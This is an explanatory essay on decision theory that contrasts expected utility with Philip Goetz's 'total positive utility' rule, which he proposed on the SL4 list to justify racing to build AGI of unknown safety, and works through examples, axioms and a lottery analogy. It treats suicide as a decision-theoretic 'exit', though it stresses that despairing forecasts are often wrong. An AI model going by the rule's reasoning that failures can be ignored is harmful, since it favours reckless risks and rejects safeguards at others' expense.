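# Decision rules for risky AI development: expected utility versus total positive utility

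## What is the choice, and where did the second rule come from?

Expected utility and total positive utility are two rules for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. Both start from how likely each possible outcome is and how good it would be. Expected utility is the standard rule in economics and decision theory, and counts every outcome, good or bad. Total positive utility counts only the outcomes that are better than being dead, and treats the rest as worth zero. Philip Goetz (2006) proposed the second rule in *Re: Why playing it safe is the most dangerous thing*, a message to SL4, a mailing list about far-future technology. The list's members were arguing over how to build artificial intelligence more capable than people.

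The choice in that argument is between a careful strategy, in which people delay advanced AI until they have good reason to think it safe, and a fast strategy, in which they build it as soon as they can without knowing whether it is safe. Goetz held that the fast strategy could be the right choice even if the careful strategy had higher expected utility.

### Expected utility and the zero level

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the person choosing. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to go to an open-air concert. Going and staying dry is worth 10 to her, going and getting soaked is worth −6, and an evening at home is worth 2 whatever the weather. The forecast gives a 70% chance of staying dry. To find the expected utility of going, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × −6 = 5.2. This is more than 2, so she goes.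 If the chance of a dry evening drops to 40%, the expected utility of going is only 0.4, so she stays home. Both sums include the soaking, and in the second case she stays home because of it.

The zero on her scale is arbitrary. If she added 100 to every number, the concert would come to 105.2 and home to 102, and she would make the same choice. But Goetz's rule discards whatever falls below zero, so he has to say where zero lies. He puts it at the point below which a person "would be better off dead", so the zero level is the utility of an outcome exactly as good as being dead. Almost everyone would prefer a soaking to being dead, so even the soaking gets a positive number on this scale, and the two rules give the same answer for everyday decisions like this one.

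Goetz defines the zero level for one person, then applies it to the future of the world without saying what it means there. The natural reading is that zero is an outcome exactly as good for humanity as not existing.

### SL4, the Singularity and Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, started the SL4 mailing list as an offshoot of Extropians, an older futurist list. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates SL4's first email to 6 February 2000 and the founding of Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to July of that year. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the most shocking level on a scale of future technologies that Yudkowsky had drawn up. Readers were to place themselves on the scale by the level they could face with "calm acceptance", according to the Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future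 shock levels*.

A former member recalls in *My recollection of how this all got started* that the list discussed all kinds of wild ideas, but that the big one was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the whole range of things human minds do. An important question was whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued at length that it would be dangerous. The former member eventually agreed, but says some people never did. A notice for the list's first online chat, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list that preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics", which may be why Goetz could use the word "Singularity" without defining it.

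The word "Singularity" had several meanings even among enthusiasts. Yudkowsky (2007), writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), distinguished three. The first is that technological change speeds up because technology feeds on itself. The second, which he credits to the writer Vernor Vinge, who coined the term, is an event horizon: once minds smarter than ours exist, humans can't predict what they will do. The third is an intelligence explosion, in which a mind improves its own intelligence, uses the gain to improve itself further, and quickly leaves humans far behind. Yudkowsky complained that people mixed these together. Participants in the SL4 exchange used the last two meanings. They talk of "launching" a Singularity, which makes sense if it is an explosion that a team can set off, and they call what comes afterwards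 opaque to us, which is the event horizon.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used his own term "Friendly AI" for the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. A system could be Friendly in this sense without having warm feelings. In his default scenario, a single "seed AI", a system designed to improve itself, would become superintelligent very fast and would then have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He advised designers to plan for a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, and for no chance to repair a fatal mistake in the first version. In that scenario, it matters enormously who switches on the first such machine and what state the machine is in.

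It also makes the stakes enormous. Yudkowsky wrote that success and failure alike could have "arbitrarily large" consequences. He compared an AI of this kind, on which billions of lives would depend, to one that ran a city's traffic and could harm a few million people. By strict arithmetic, he noted, a 0.1% chance of the first should weigh as much in planning as a 100% chance of the second. This is an expected-utility calculation, which here multiplies a small probability by a large stake. Yudkowsky said he was not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian but thought the point was valid. Readers of SL4 would have found this reasoning familiar.

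In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled his earlier arguments for continuing "forward at full speed" and his reasons for tolerating the risk of proceeding without full knowledge. He dated his change of mind to late 2002, after which his rule was not to go ahead until he knew positively that the ground was safe. So when Goetz wrote in 2006, he was arguing against the settled position of the list's founder.

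### The exchange of 24 February 2006

Goetz's message is a reply to one by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher also prominent in these circles. Goertzel had called Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing on the subject he had read in many years, but he did not share Yudkowsky's alarm. Writing to a member named Peter, he made two points.

Goertzel's first disagreement with Yudkowsky was about extinction. Yudkowsky had sometimes proposed that a Singularity not properly planned with Friendly AI in mind was almost certain to kill everyone. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky had shown only that this was a significant possibility. He still held that view in a later essay, *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, where he wrote that anyone who wanted a clear argument for near-certain disaster basically had to construct it themselves, and that he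 did not accept the premises. Goetz conceded more than Goertzel did. He allowed that human extinction might be a likely outcome, but he considered the extinction of all life unlikely and definitely bad.

Goertzel's second point was that Peter had misread Goetz, who thought there were better options than rushing in blindly but that they were unrealistic. Goertzel then offered what he called a caricature of the reasoning. In this version, if well-meaning people launch a Singularity before "the jerks in power" understand what is going on, the chance of a good outcome is about 50/50. That figure comes from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. If well-meaning people hold back, the chance is much lower, because those in power will probably find some way to ruin things. A long period of peaceful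 study would be better in principle, but it will not happen, because once the technology is close enough, the same people in power will pay to have it developed quickly and unsafely.

For AGI in particular, Goertzel put the case in terms of three times. Making AGI that is provably safe is very hard and takes time X. A "dedicated maverick team" may find it easier to make AGI of unknown safety, which takes time Y. Someone malicious will make unsafe and nasty AI after time Z. Then, if

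Y < Z < X

it may be best to build the AGI of unknown safety.

Both inequalities matter. If X were shorter than Z, the careful project would finish before the malicious one, and there would be no reason to hurry. If Z were shorter than Y, the malicious AI would arrive before the maverick team had an AI to run, and hurrying would not help. Goertzel concludes only that the gamble "may" be optimal. Whether the times fall in this order is a factual question, and he does not estimate any of them.

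Goetz accepted this version ("Yes! That's what I meant, thank you") but stressed that the AI of time Z "would be deliberately designed to lead to totalitarianism". Goertzel's version could be read as a warning about bad people building an AI carelessly. In Goetz's version, the makers intend tyranny and the AI works as intended. The careful strategy could then fail by leaving humanity alive under a regime it would never have chosen. Goetz's next step builds on this possibility, since people might judge such a life worse than no life at all.

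He then suggested adding "the notion of negative utility" to the argument. He came to the idea through a theory of why lottery tickets sell well in poor communities. In that theory, a person who expects a life below the zero level can treat every losing outcome as zero, because suicide is always available. Under the general rule he drew from this, a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome above the zero level by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the action with the largest total. Outcomes below the zero level contribute nothing, however bad they are. Goetz called the total the "positive area" of a probability distribution and the whole idea "this negative utility theory". "Total positive utility" is a plainer name for the total.

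He then applied the rule to AI. He believed he had already argued that the careful approach has a probability near 1 of leading to an outcome below zero. He gave the fast approach, which he called "damn-the-torpedoes", a "greater-than-epsilon" probability of an outcome above zero, where epsilon is the usual mathematical symbol for a very small number. He concluded that the fast approach seems to have the greater summed positive utility, "EVEN if the expected utility of the cautious approach is greater" (his capitals). He gave no other figures for either strategy, and he did not say how much worse the fast one might be when it failed, which his rule does not take into account.

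### Two separate arguments

The message runs together an argument about timing and an argument about how to count outcomes. Someone could accept either and reject the other.

The timing argument is about who will build what, and in what order, and it needs no new decision rule. Suppose Goertzel's caricature is accurate, so that acting early gives even odds of a good future and waiting gives much worse odds. If the good outcomes are equally good either way, and the failures about equally bad, expected utility already favours acting early, without discarding any outcomes. Someone who accepts the timing argument and keeps the standard rule will still want to know how bad the maverick team's failures could be, because a terrible enough failure could reverse the answer.

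The counting argument applies to choice in general and does not depend on a race. The buyer of a lottery ticket in Goetz's example has no rival and no deadline, so if his rule is right, it would hold even if no malicious AI were ever coming. The rule also does not favour haste in itself. A person who accepted it but thought that careful work had a good chance of ending well might find that the careful strategy had the greater total positive utility, and choose it. Goetz needs the timing argument to support the claim that the careful strategy is nearly hopeless, and given that claim, the rule favours haste.

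All this comes from a few hundred words that Goetz wrote on a mailing list as a friendly addition to someone else's summary. The rule has no literature under the name "total positive utility". A mailing-list message can't be expected to have the definitions and replies to objections that a journal article would have.

Others besides Goetz made at least the timing half of the argument. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky reported that AGI researchers who heard about Friendly AI tended to reply that if they delayed to work on safety, projects with no concern for it would "beat you to the punch". One reader commented that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI. In Goertzel's notation, this is the claim that X is greater than Y.

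In 2006 nobody on the list was close to having such a machine. Companies now spend heavily on building general AI, each aware that the others are doing the same, and researchers now model the intelligence explosion in detail. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes the ways AI could speed up its own progress and predicts that the software loop, in which AI systems improve AI software, will be the first to run without people. A developer that believes a worse actor is close behind faces roughly the choice Goetz described. If its own system could fail in ways worse than extinction, it also has to decide whether to count those outcomes.

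## How is total positive utility calculated, and when do the two rules disagree?

Expected utility is a single sum, but it comes apart easily. Put the outcomes above the zero level in one group and those below it in another, multiply each utility by its probability, and add up each group separately. Call the first total the upside. Call the second, with its minus sign removed, the downside. Then

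expected utility = upside − downside

This way of looking at a gamble is old. Siedner (2015), in *Risk of Monetary Gambles*, quotes the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who told his readers to multiply the benefit of each favourable event by its probability, add up the results, and subtract the corresponding sum for unfavourable events. If the second sum is larger, Laplace wrote, "hope is changed to fear". Goetz's rule, total positive utility, uses only the first sum.

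In symbols, let U be the utility of whatever outcome occurs, and let E stand for the probability-weighted average. The expression max(U, 0) means "U if U is above zero, otherwise zero". So

total positive utility = E[max(U, 0)]

The downside is E[max(−U, 0)], and subtracting it from the upside gives back E[U], the ordinary expected utility.

### What "total" means

Goetz's wording was inconsistent. He wrote of an "average", of comparing expected utilities over part of a distribution, and of "the integral of utility over all outcomes under which utility is positive". A reader could take this to mean a plain sum of the utilities of the good outcomes, or the average utility of an outcome given that it is good, but neither makes a usable rule.

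A plain sum is flawed because it depends on how finely someone describes the future. Suppose a strategy has a 20% chance of a success worth +100. The plain sum is 100. Splitting the success by the day of the week on which it happens gives seven good outcomes worth +100 each, so the plain sum becomes 700, although nothing in the world has changed. Weighting by probability gives a total of 20 either way, because the seven outcomes share the same 20%. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built this feature into his version of expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a person who can divide the possibility of rain coarsely, by whether she goes to the beach, or finely, by millimetres per hour. Each way the rain could come about counts in proportion to its probability.

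Averaging only the good outcomes has a different fault, because it ignores how likely success is. A one-in-a-million chance of +100 would average 100 and beat a guaranteed +99. Goetz's lottery example rules out this reading, because he averages the small chance of a good life with the large chance of zero, counting the zeros at their full probability.

Goetz's definition sums utility over a whole future life, then sets the total to zero if it is negative. A future with a good decade worth +10 followed by a bad century worth −50 sums to −40, so it counts as zero. Setting negative periods to zero before summing would give +10 instead. Goetz seems to use this second method when he applies his theory to crack addiction, which he describes as planning for a brief good period and then a long bad one. Under his own formula, if that plan's total is negative, it scores zero unless the person leaves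 before the bad period. In the examples below, each number stands for an entire future.

### The running example

The numbers in this example are invented, not estimated. The careful strategy has a 98% chance of a utility of −10, which is somewhat worse than not existing, and a 2% chance of +100. The fast strategy has an 80% chance of −100 and a 20% chance of +100.

| Strategy | Outcomes | Upside (total positive utility) | Downside | Expected utility |
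|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98% of −10, 2% of +100 | 2 | 9.8 | −7.8 |
| Fast | 80% of −100, 20% of +100 | 20 | 80 | −60 |

The careful strategy's expected utility is 52.2 points higher, but the fast strategy's total positive utility is ten times as large. Goetz meant this reversal when he said that the fast approach could win even with the lower expected utility.

The table also shows what a reversal needs in general. For Goetz's rule to favour the fast strategy, the fast strategy must have more upside. For expected utility to favour the careful one, the fast strategy must have so much more downside that the difference outweighs its advantage. Putting these together gives

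0 < extra upside < extra downside

where "extra" means the fast strategy's figure minus the careful strategy's. In the running example the extra upside is 20 − 2 = 18 and the extra downside is 80 − 9.8 = 70.2, so the condition holds. If the extra upside were negative, Goetz's rule would favour the careful strategy. If it were more than 70.2, expected utility would favour the fast one as well, and nobody would need a new rule to justify hurrying.

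Whether the two rules disagree depends on how bad the fast strategy's failures are. If a fast failure has utility −x and everything else in the example stays fixed, the fast strategy's expected utility is 20 − 0.8x, which equals the careful strategy's −7.8 when x is 34.75. Both rules favour the fast strategy when x is below 34.75, and they disagree at every higher value.

Goetz's premises don't guarantee his conclusion. He supposes that the careful approach is nearly certain to end below zero and that the fast approach has more than a negligible chance of ending above it. But the careful approach could still have the larger upside if its rare successes were valuable enough. If careful work had only a 1% chance of success, but success would be worth +1,000 because people had taken the time to get things right, its upside would be 10. A fast strategy with a 5% chance of +100 would have an upside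 of 5. Both premises are more or less true in this case, yet Goetz's rule favours the careful strategy. He also needs to assume that a careful success would not be better by enough to make up for its lower probability.

### When the choice of rule makes no difference

If neither strategy has an outcome with negative utility, as in the choice about the concert, both downsides are zero and the two rules give the same numbers.

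At the other extreme, if every outcome of every option is below zero, total positive utility scores every option at zero and gives no guidance. A guaranteed −10 ties with a guaranteed −100. Expected utility still ranks the −10 higher, and most people would think one option was better than the other.

The rules also agree when both strategies have the same good outcome and the same bad outcome, differing only in their odds. Say success is worth G, failure is worth −B, and the chance of success is p. Expected utility is pG − (1 − p)B, and total positive utility is pG. Both increase with p, so both rules favour whichever strategy is more likely to succeed. Goertzel's caricature of the case for haste has this form if all successes are equally good and all failures equally bad, so that argument doesn't need a new rule.

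So if success is equally good either way, Goetz's rule can favour the fast strategy when expected utility favours the careful one only if the fast strategy's failures are worse. Goetz's rule favours the fast strategy only if it is more likely to succeed, which means it fails less often. Its expected downside can then be larger only if its failures are worse. This is awkward for a supporter of the rule, because the rule changes the decision only when the failures it ignores are unusually bad.

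The rules can also disagree when the successes differ in value, even if the careful strategy is likely to succeed. Suppose the careful strategy has a 90% chance of a good future worth +50 and a 10% chance of −10, while the fast strategy has a 50% chance of +100 and a 50% chance of −100. The careful strategy's expected utility is 45 − 1 = 44, and the fast strategy's is 50 − 50 = 0. Total positive utility leaves out the negative terms, so it is 45 for the careful strategy and 50 for the fast one, and Goetz's rule favours the fast strategy.

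In this example, the fast strategy's failures are both worse and more frequent, but the two rules can disagree even when all failures are equally bad. If every failure has a utility of −20, expected utility still favours the careful strategy, by 43 to 40, while total positive utility still favours the fast one. The careful strategy then has the smaller downside only because it fails less often.

Goetz did not argue for anything like this. He defended haste on the grounds that caution was almost sure to fail. But the rule can still do harm when someone who rejects that claim adopts it. That person will give up a very probable good future for a gamble with a large enough payoff, without considering how bad it would be to lose.

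### Expected utility with a flat stretch

Total positive utility is mathematically a case of expected utility, although Goetz presents it as a rival. It is the expected value of a new utility function, v, which equals U wherever U is above zero and equals zero everywhere else. A person who follows Goetz's rule is therefore maximising expected utility, with v in place of U.

This matters because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem assumes that a person's preferences between lotteries, meaning options with known probabilities, satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. Continuity requires that if she ranks B between A and C, some mixture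 of A and C is as good to her as B. Independence requires that her ranking of two lotteries stays the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value they maximise. Total positive utility is the expected value of a function, so by the "if" half of the theorem, anyone who ranks options by it satisfies all four axioms.

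This answers a possible objection that a person following Goetz's rule must be incoherent. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an explanatory article from a website on mathematics and AI, illustrates incoherence with pizza. A man prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He has a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. He then accepts a free swap for onions, and another for mushrooms, which leaves him with his original slice and one penny less. A follower of Goetz's rule can't have circular preferences like these, because the rule assigns one number to each option and ranks the options by those numbers. The axioms permit both v and U, and don't determine whether the numbers are sensible.

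The dispute is therefore about the utility function, specifically whether a decision-maker should count a future at −100 as worse than one at −10 or treat the two as equal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility with three holiday destinations. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find where Bangkok falls on her utility scale, we offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If this happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

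We can apply the same procedure to futures. Someone who maximises the expected value of U is indifferent between a certain −10 and a lottery with a 45% chance of +100 and a 55% chance of −100. A follower of Goetz's rule values the certain −10 at zero, so she prefers a lottery between the same outcomes if it has any chance of +100, and is indifferent only when that chance is zero. An observer who measured her utilities this way would assign the same number to −10 and −100, and would have no reason to think she saw any difference between them.

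This raises the question of what Goetz meant by "utility". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a long disagreement over whether a utility function corresponds to something real, such as how strongly a person desires an outcome or how good she thinks it is, or is only a convenient way of representing her preferences. If it only represents preferences, then someone who consistently follows Goetz's rule has v as her utility function, and there is no sense in which the careful strategy has the higher expected utility for her. Goetz's case, in which the fast strategy is the right choice despite its lower expected utility, could never arise. His claim makes sense only if utility corresponds to something real, so that the chooser can think −100 is worse than −10 and still ignore the difference when she acts. She then needs to explain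 why the difference shouldn't affect her choice. Goetz's explanation is that a person can always give up and end at zero, which is a claim about what she is able to do, not about the axioms.

### What follows from the flat stretch

Because v turns upwards at zero, it is convex, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an expected-utility maximiser with a convex utility function seeks risk. The usual case concerns money, but here the quantity at risk is U itself. A guaranteed zero and an even bet between +10 and −10 are equally good measured by U, but measured by v the guaranteed zero is worth 0 and the bet is worth 5. The bet is still worth 5 if the losing outcome is −1,000 instead of −10.

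The rule produces an appetite for risk only when a gamble has possible outcomes on both sides of zero. Above zero the function is a straight line, so a follower of the rule is indifferent between a certain +50 and an even bet on +40 or +60, just as an ordinary maximiser of U would be. Below zero she is indifferent between all outcomes. Risk-weighted theories, which change the weight given to better and worse outcomes but not the utility function, can also produce an appetite for risk when all the outcomes are on the same side of zero.

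The flat stretch also affects safety work. Suppose an engineer on the fast project proposes a safeguard that would raise the utility of failure from −100 to −1, barely worse than not existing, but lower the chance of success from 20% to 19.9%. The fast strategy's expected utility would rise from −60 to about +19, but its total positive utility would fall from 20 to 19.9, so a team following Goetz's rule would reject the safeguard. If the safeguard didn't lower the chance of success, the team would be indifferent to it and have no reason to spend any time installing it.

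Goetz's rule respects dominance only weakly. One option dominates another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some cases. The rule never ranks a dominated option higher, but it often ranks the two as equal. Using expected utility to break ties would get the safeguard with no downside installed, but not the one that comes with a loss of a tenth of a percentage point.

### The rule that counts only the downside

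The other half of Laplace's calculation, the expected loss, has also been studied formally. Siedner uses its size to measure how risky a monetary gamble is, in an ordinary investor's sense of the word. His measure replaces every gain with zero and then takes the average, whereas Goetz's rule replaces every loss with zero. Siedner gives the example of a person who wants to cross a highway to reach a gold bar. The traffic and the width of the road affect the risk, but he argues that the size of the gold bar does not.

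In the running example this measure gives 9.8 for careful and 80 for fast, so someone who wanted only to minimise it would choose the careful strategy. As a complete decision rule it would be absurd, because it would prefer a certain zero to any gamble with a chance of loss, however large the possible gain. It would even reject a 99.9% chance of +100 with a 0.1% chance of −1. Siedner offers his index only as a measure of risk, and says that gains greatly affect whether a gamble is worth taking. Goetz's rule is meant for making choices, but it has no further step that accounts for losses.

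Siedner derived his index from five axioms, which help show what is contentious in Goetz's rule. Two of them, Independence and Continuity, are borrowed from von Neumann and Morgenstern. A third is that with equal chances of losing, the bigger loss is riskier. A fourth is, roughly, that adding the same extra loss to two gambles with the same probability doesn't change which is riskier. The last, "Invariance to Possible Gains", is that two gambles with the same losses are equally risky whatever their gains. Siedner proved that his index satisfies all five axioms and that any other measure that does so ranks gambles in the same order.

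Siedner does not discuss a rule like Goetz's, but his proof can be adapted to it. If every gain is swapped for a loss of the same size, and every loss for a gain, the expected loss becomes the expected gain, and the axioms, reversed in the same way, together pick out total positive utility. Most of the reversed axioms look harmless. With equal chances of winning, the bigger prize is better, and adding the same extra gain to two gambles doesn't change which is better. But few people would accept without argument the counterpart of Invariance to Possible Gains, under which two gambles with the same gains are equally good, whatever their losses. Siedner could defend his version by pointing out that he was measuring risk. The reversed version is about which gamble to choose, so it needs a different defence.

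According to Cumova and Nawrocki (2014), in *Portfolio optimization in an upside potential and downside risk framework*, portfolio analysis usually measures downside risk using returns below a target. The main drawback of this measure is that it assumes investors' utility rises linearly above the target. Several researchers therefore proposed analysing it together with a matching measure for returns above the target. Total positive utility is the simplest of these upside measures, with the target set at zero. The portfolio literature uses upside measures like this alongside the downside measure, whereas Goetz uses total positive utility alone.

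### Moving the zero

Expected utility has no special zero, which is why adding 100 to every number in the concert example changed nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares utility to temperature, which can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit even though the two scales have different zeros and degrees of different sizes. Goetz's rule is like an instruction to ignore all differences in temperature below zero, which no one can follow without knowing which scale to use. For example, 20 degrees Fahrenheit is below zero in Celsius. Doubling every utility makes no difference to either rule, since it leaves zero where it was.

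Adding 100 to every outcome in the running example gives the careful strategy a 98% chance of +90 and a 2% chance of +200, so its expected utility is 92.2. The fast strategy now has an 80% chance of 0 and a 20% chance of +200, so its expected utility is 40. The careful strategy still leads by 52.2 points, as it did before. But because no outcome is negative any more, each strategy's total positive utility now equals its expected utility, and a follower of Goetz's rule who had chosen the fast strategy switches to the careful one.

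The switch occurs only when the chooser decides that every future is 100 points better, compared with not existing, than she had thought. Being dead then stays at zero while all the futures move up. If she merely relabels the scale so that being dead is +100, the rule should use +100 as its cutoff, and the answer stays the same.

She would have to revise her opinion by far less than 100 points to change the ranking. If she adds 34 points to every outcome, the fast strategy still has the higher total positive utility, 26.8 to 26.2, but if she adds 35, the careful strategy leads by 27.2 to 27. The ranking changes at exactly 34.75, which is also the severity of fast failures at which the two rules start to disagree. The figures match because raising every outcome by 34.75 and then cutting at zero ranks the strategies the same way as leaving the outcomes alone and cutting at −34.75. Cutting there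 makes every fast failure count as −34.75.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that an option has no absolute utility "without further assumptions". Two people can rank the three holidays in the same order, and be indifferent at the same odds, even if Cardiff is "a dream come true" for one and "the best of a bad lot" for the other. This difference doesn't affect which trip they book if they choose by expected utility. Similarly, two people deciding about AI might agree on the probability of every future, and on every possible gamble among those futures, but disagree about how the futures compare with humanity not existing at all. They would choose the same strategy under expected utility, but under Goetz's rule one might choose the careful strategy and the other the fast one. To settle their disagreement, they would have to work out where not existing belongs on the utility scale.

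## Does being able to give up justify ignoring bad outcomes?

Goetz's rule rests on the claim that nobody has to endure an outcome below the zero level. To use invented numbers, suppose his lottery player's life is worth −20 without a ticket, −20.1 with a losing ticket because the money is gone, and +50 after a win. The chance of winning is one in a million. By expected utility, buying the ticket is a mistake, because the lost money lowers utility by 0.1 and the chance of winning adds only about 0.00007. But if both of the bad lives count as zero, going without a ticket is worth 0 and buying one is worth 0.00005. Losing no longer lowers the total, so even a tiny chance of winning is enough to favor buying the ticket.

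Goetz added that someone who loses the lottery doesn't have to die. The loser "merely begins looking for other low-probability branches", such as the next lottery. This is a more believable picture of lottery players, but it undermines the calculation, because a person gets zero only by dying. If she stays alive and buys another ticket, she lives the life worth −20.1. Goetz could reply that the hope of a later win makes staying alive worthwhile. In that case her life, counted with all its later chances, was already worth more than zero, so there was no negative value to replace with zero.

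### The 2009 version

In 2009 Goetz returned to lotteries in a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. Someone there had suggested that lottery players are irrational because the average ticket loses money. Goetz answered that money is only the input to a utility function, and that utility functions are S-shaped: steep around zero and nearly flat far above or below it. He offered this one:

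u(x) = k × [1/(1 + e^(−x)) − 0.5]

Here x is how much a person has, k sets the scale and e is about 2.718. People far in debt are on the lower flat part of the curve, where gaining or losing $5 makes little difference to them. If they gain $5, a creditor may take it or they may lose $4 in benefits.

Goetz's curve can greatly change the odds a buyer will accept. Suppose a ticket leaves the buyer 10 units richer if it wins and 1 unit poorer if it loses. A buyer who cared only about the average return would want at least a 1 in 11 chance of winning. On the curve with k = 1, a buyer who starts at x = 0 would want almost a 1 in 3 chance, while a buyer who starts at −5 would accept about 1 in 235.

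All of this is ordinary expected utility. In 2006 Goetz had contrasted his rule with expected utility, but in 2009 he presented gambling by the poor as something expected utility can recommend, once people stop confusing it with expected money. He also kept the floor, suggesting that a rational person might set u to zero for every x below zero because suicide is always available. That function differs from the S-curve, which keeps falling toward −k/2 as x decreases.

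The S-curve doesn't support the argument about AI. It describes how little a few dollars matter to someone deep in debt. In the running example, −10 and −100 are already utilities, so they already reflect a judgment that one future is much worse than the other. No fact about the usefulness of money can make them equal. Goetz's case for treating them as equal therefore depends on being able to give up.

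Economics supports his remark about benefits, and this support doesn't require an S-curve either. *Means Tested Public Assistance and the Demand for State Lottery Tickets* shows that means-tested benefits could lead rational people to gamble even if they have standard utility functions, in which each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. Someone who loses benefits as her savings grow keeps little of a small gain but may keep most of a very large one.

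Several of Goetz's readers accepted that a bet with a negative average return can make sense, but still thought the lottery was a bad bet. One pointed out that a casino offers the same opportunity at far better odds. This is hard to answer, because even someone who counts every loss as zero should prefer a larger chance of the same win, so the casino is the better bet under Goetz's own rule. Others suspected that players had better uses for the money. Many people spend hundreds of dollars a year on tickets, which could pay for a first step out of trouble.

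Another reader proposed testing whether players calculate expected utility. If they do, making a win ten times less likely should cut the price they would pay for a ticket to a tenth, but the reader expected sales to stay about the same. Goetz replied that his theory predicted this too, because people who treat every outcome below zero as equivalent would go on buying. His reply is consistent, but as someone else observed, the theory also implies that a person who is no worse off after losing should spend all her money on tickets, and poor people plainly don't.

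The reader with the test thought that known biases already explained ticket sales, since people have little feeling for how small a small probability is. Goetz replied that behaviour can have several causes, which is true but doesn't show how much his own cause explains. A related complaint was that an observer can make many choices look rational by assuming the right appetite for risk. On the S-curve, for example, if the buyer starts at −20 instead of −5, a chance of about 1 in 760 million of reaching +5 is enough to justify the ticket. Goetz eventually softened his conclusion, claiming only that some players may be deciding much more rationally than people think.

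### How reliable must the exit be?

Goetz assumes that the exit always works. Suppose instead that it works in a share q of bad outcomes, whatever their severity, and that in the rest the person has to live through what happens. The value of an option is then

upside − (1 − q) × downside

This is total positive utility when q is 1 and expected utility when q is 0. Where a person falls between the two rules depends on a fact about the world, how often she could really get out.

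In the running example, the two strategies then have these values:

| Share of bad outcomes with a working exit | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −7.8 | −60 |
| 50% | −2.9 | −20 |
| 74.4% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 12 |
| 100% | 2 | 20 |

The fast strategy has 18 more upside and 70.2 more downside, so it has the higher expected utility only if (1 − q) × 70.2 is less than 18. The exit must therefore work in more than about 74% of cases (q). This required share rises with the severity of failure. If a failure of the fast strategy were worth −1,000 instead of −100, the exit would have to work in almost 98% of cases.

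The exit might also be more reliable after one strategy than after the other, but the reliability of the careful strategy's exit hardly matters. The fast strategy would need an exit that worked 65% of the time if careful failures never offered one, and 77.5% of the time if they always did. The result depends almost entirely on whether people can get out of the worst outcomes, which the fast strategy produces. Escape may be much harder for a whole civilisation than for one person.

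The exit works like a financial option. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share ends up above that price, she buys it and keeps the difference. Otherwise, she lets the option lapse and gets nothing. If S is the share's final price and K is the fixed price, her payoff is max(S − K, 0), which has the same form as Goetz's max(U, 0). An option is worth more when the share price varies more widely, because bigger rises increase the payoff while deeper falls still leave it at zero. Similarly, the exit is worth more under the fast strategy, because its outcomes vary more widely.

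A perfect exit cancels the whole downside, so it adds 9.8 to the expected utility of the careful strategy and 80 to that of the fast one. It is therefore worth most to whoever takes the most dangerous course. A financial option can also limit its holder's losses, but the holder has paid for it and the seller has agreed to take the loss, whereas Goetz's lottery player has no such contract with anyone.

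### What giving up costs one person

Even a perfectly reliable exit might not have a utility of zero. The person may dread it and suffer before reaching it. Her death would also hurt the people who love her, often for the rest of their lives, and if she cares about them, that harm belongs in her utilities. If all this makes leaving worth −c, she would leave only the outcomes worse than −c, and each of those would count as −c. In the running example, the fast strategy ranks higher only while c is below 34.75, the same figure at which the ranking changed when the whole scale moved. If c is higher, the careful strategy ranks higher even though nobody is ever trapped.

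A losing lottery ticket also has a cost. Kearney (2002), in *State Lotteries and Consumer Behavior*, found that when a state introduced a lottery, households cut their other spending by an average of $46 a month. Low-income households cut theirs by 2.5%, or 3.1% where the lottery included instant games, and the cuts fell partly on food, rent and other bills. Almost all players stay alive after losing, and they and their children live with those cuts.

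A more serious problem is that the judgement "my life is below zero" is a forecast, and people make it when they are least able to see past the present. A 2002 review by Owens, Horrocks and House covered 90 studies that followed people who had survived self-harm. More than nine years later, around 7% had died by suicide. That rate is high, and every such crisis should be taken seriously, but the great majority did not die by suicide. The figure is imperfect evidence that people stop wanting to die, since some of them had never wanted to. Many will have had treatment or support in those years, but a person in despair tends to leave the possibility of such help out of her forecast.

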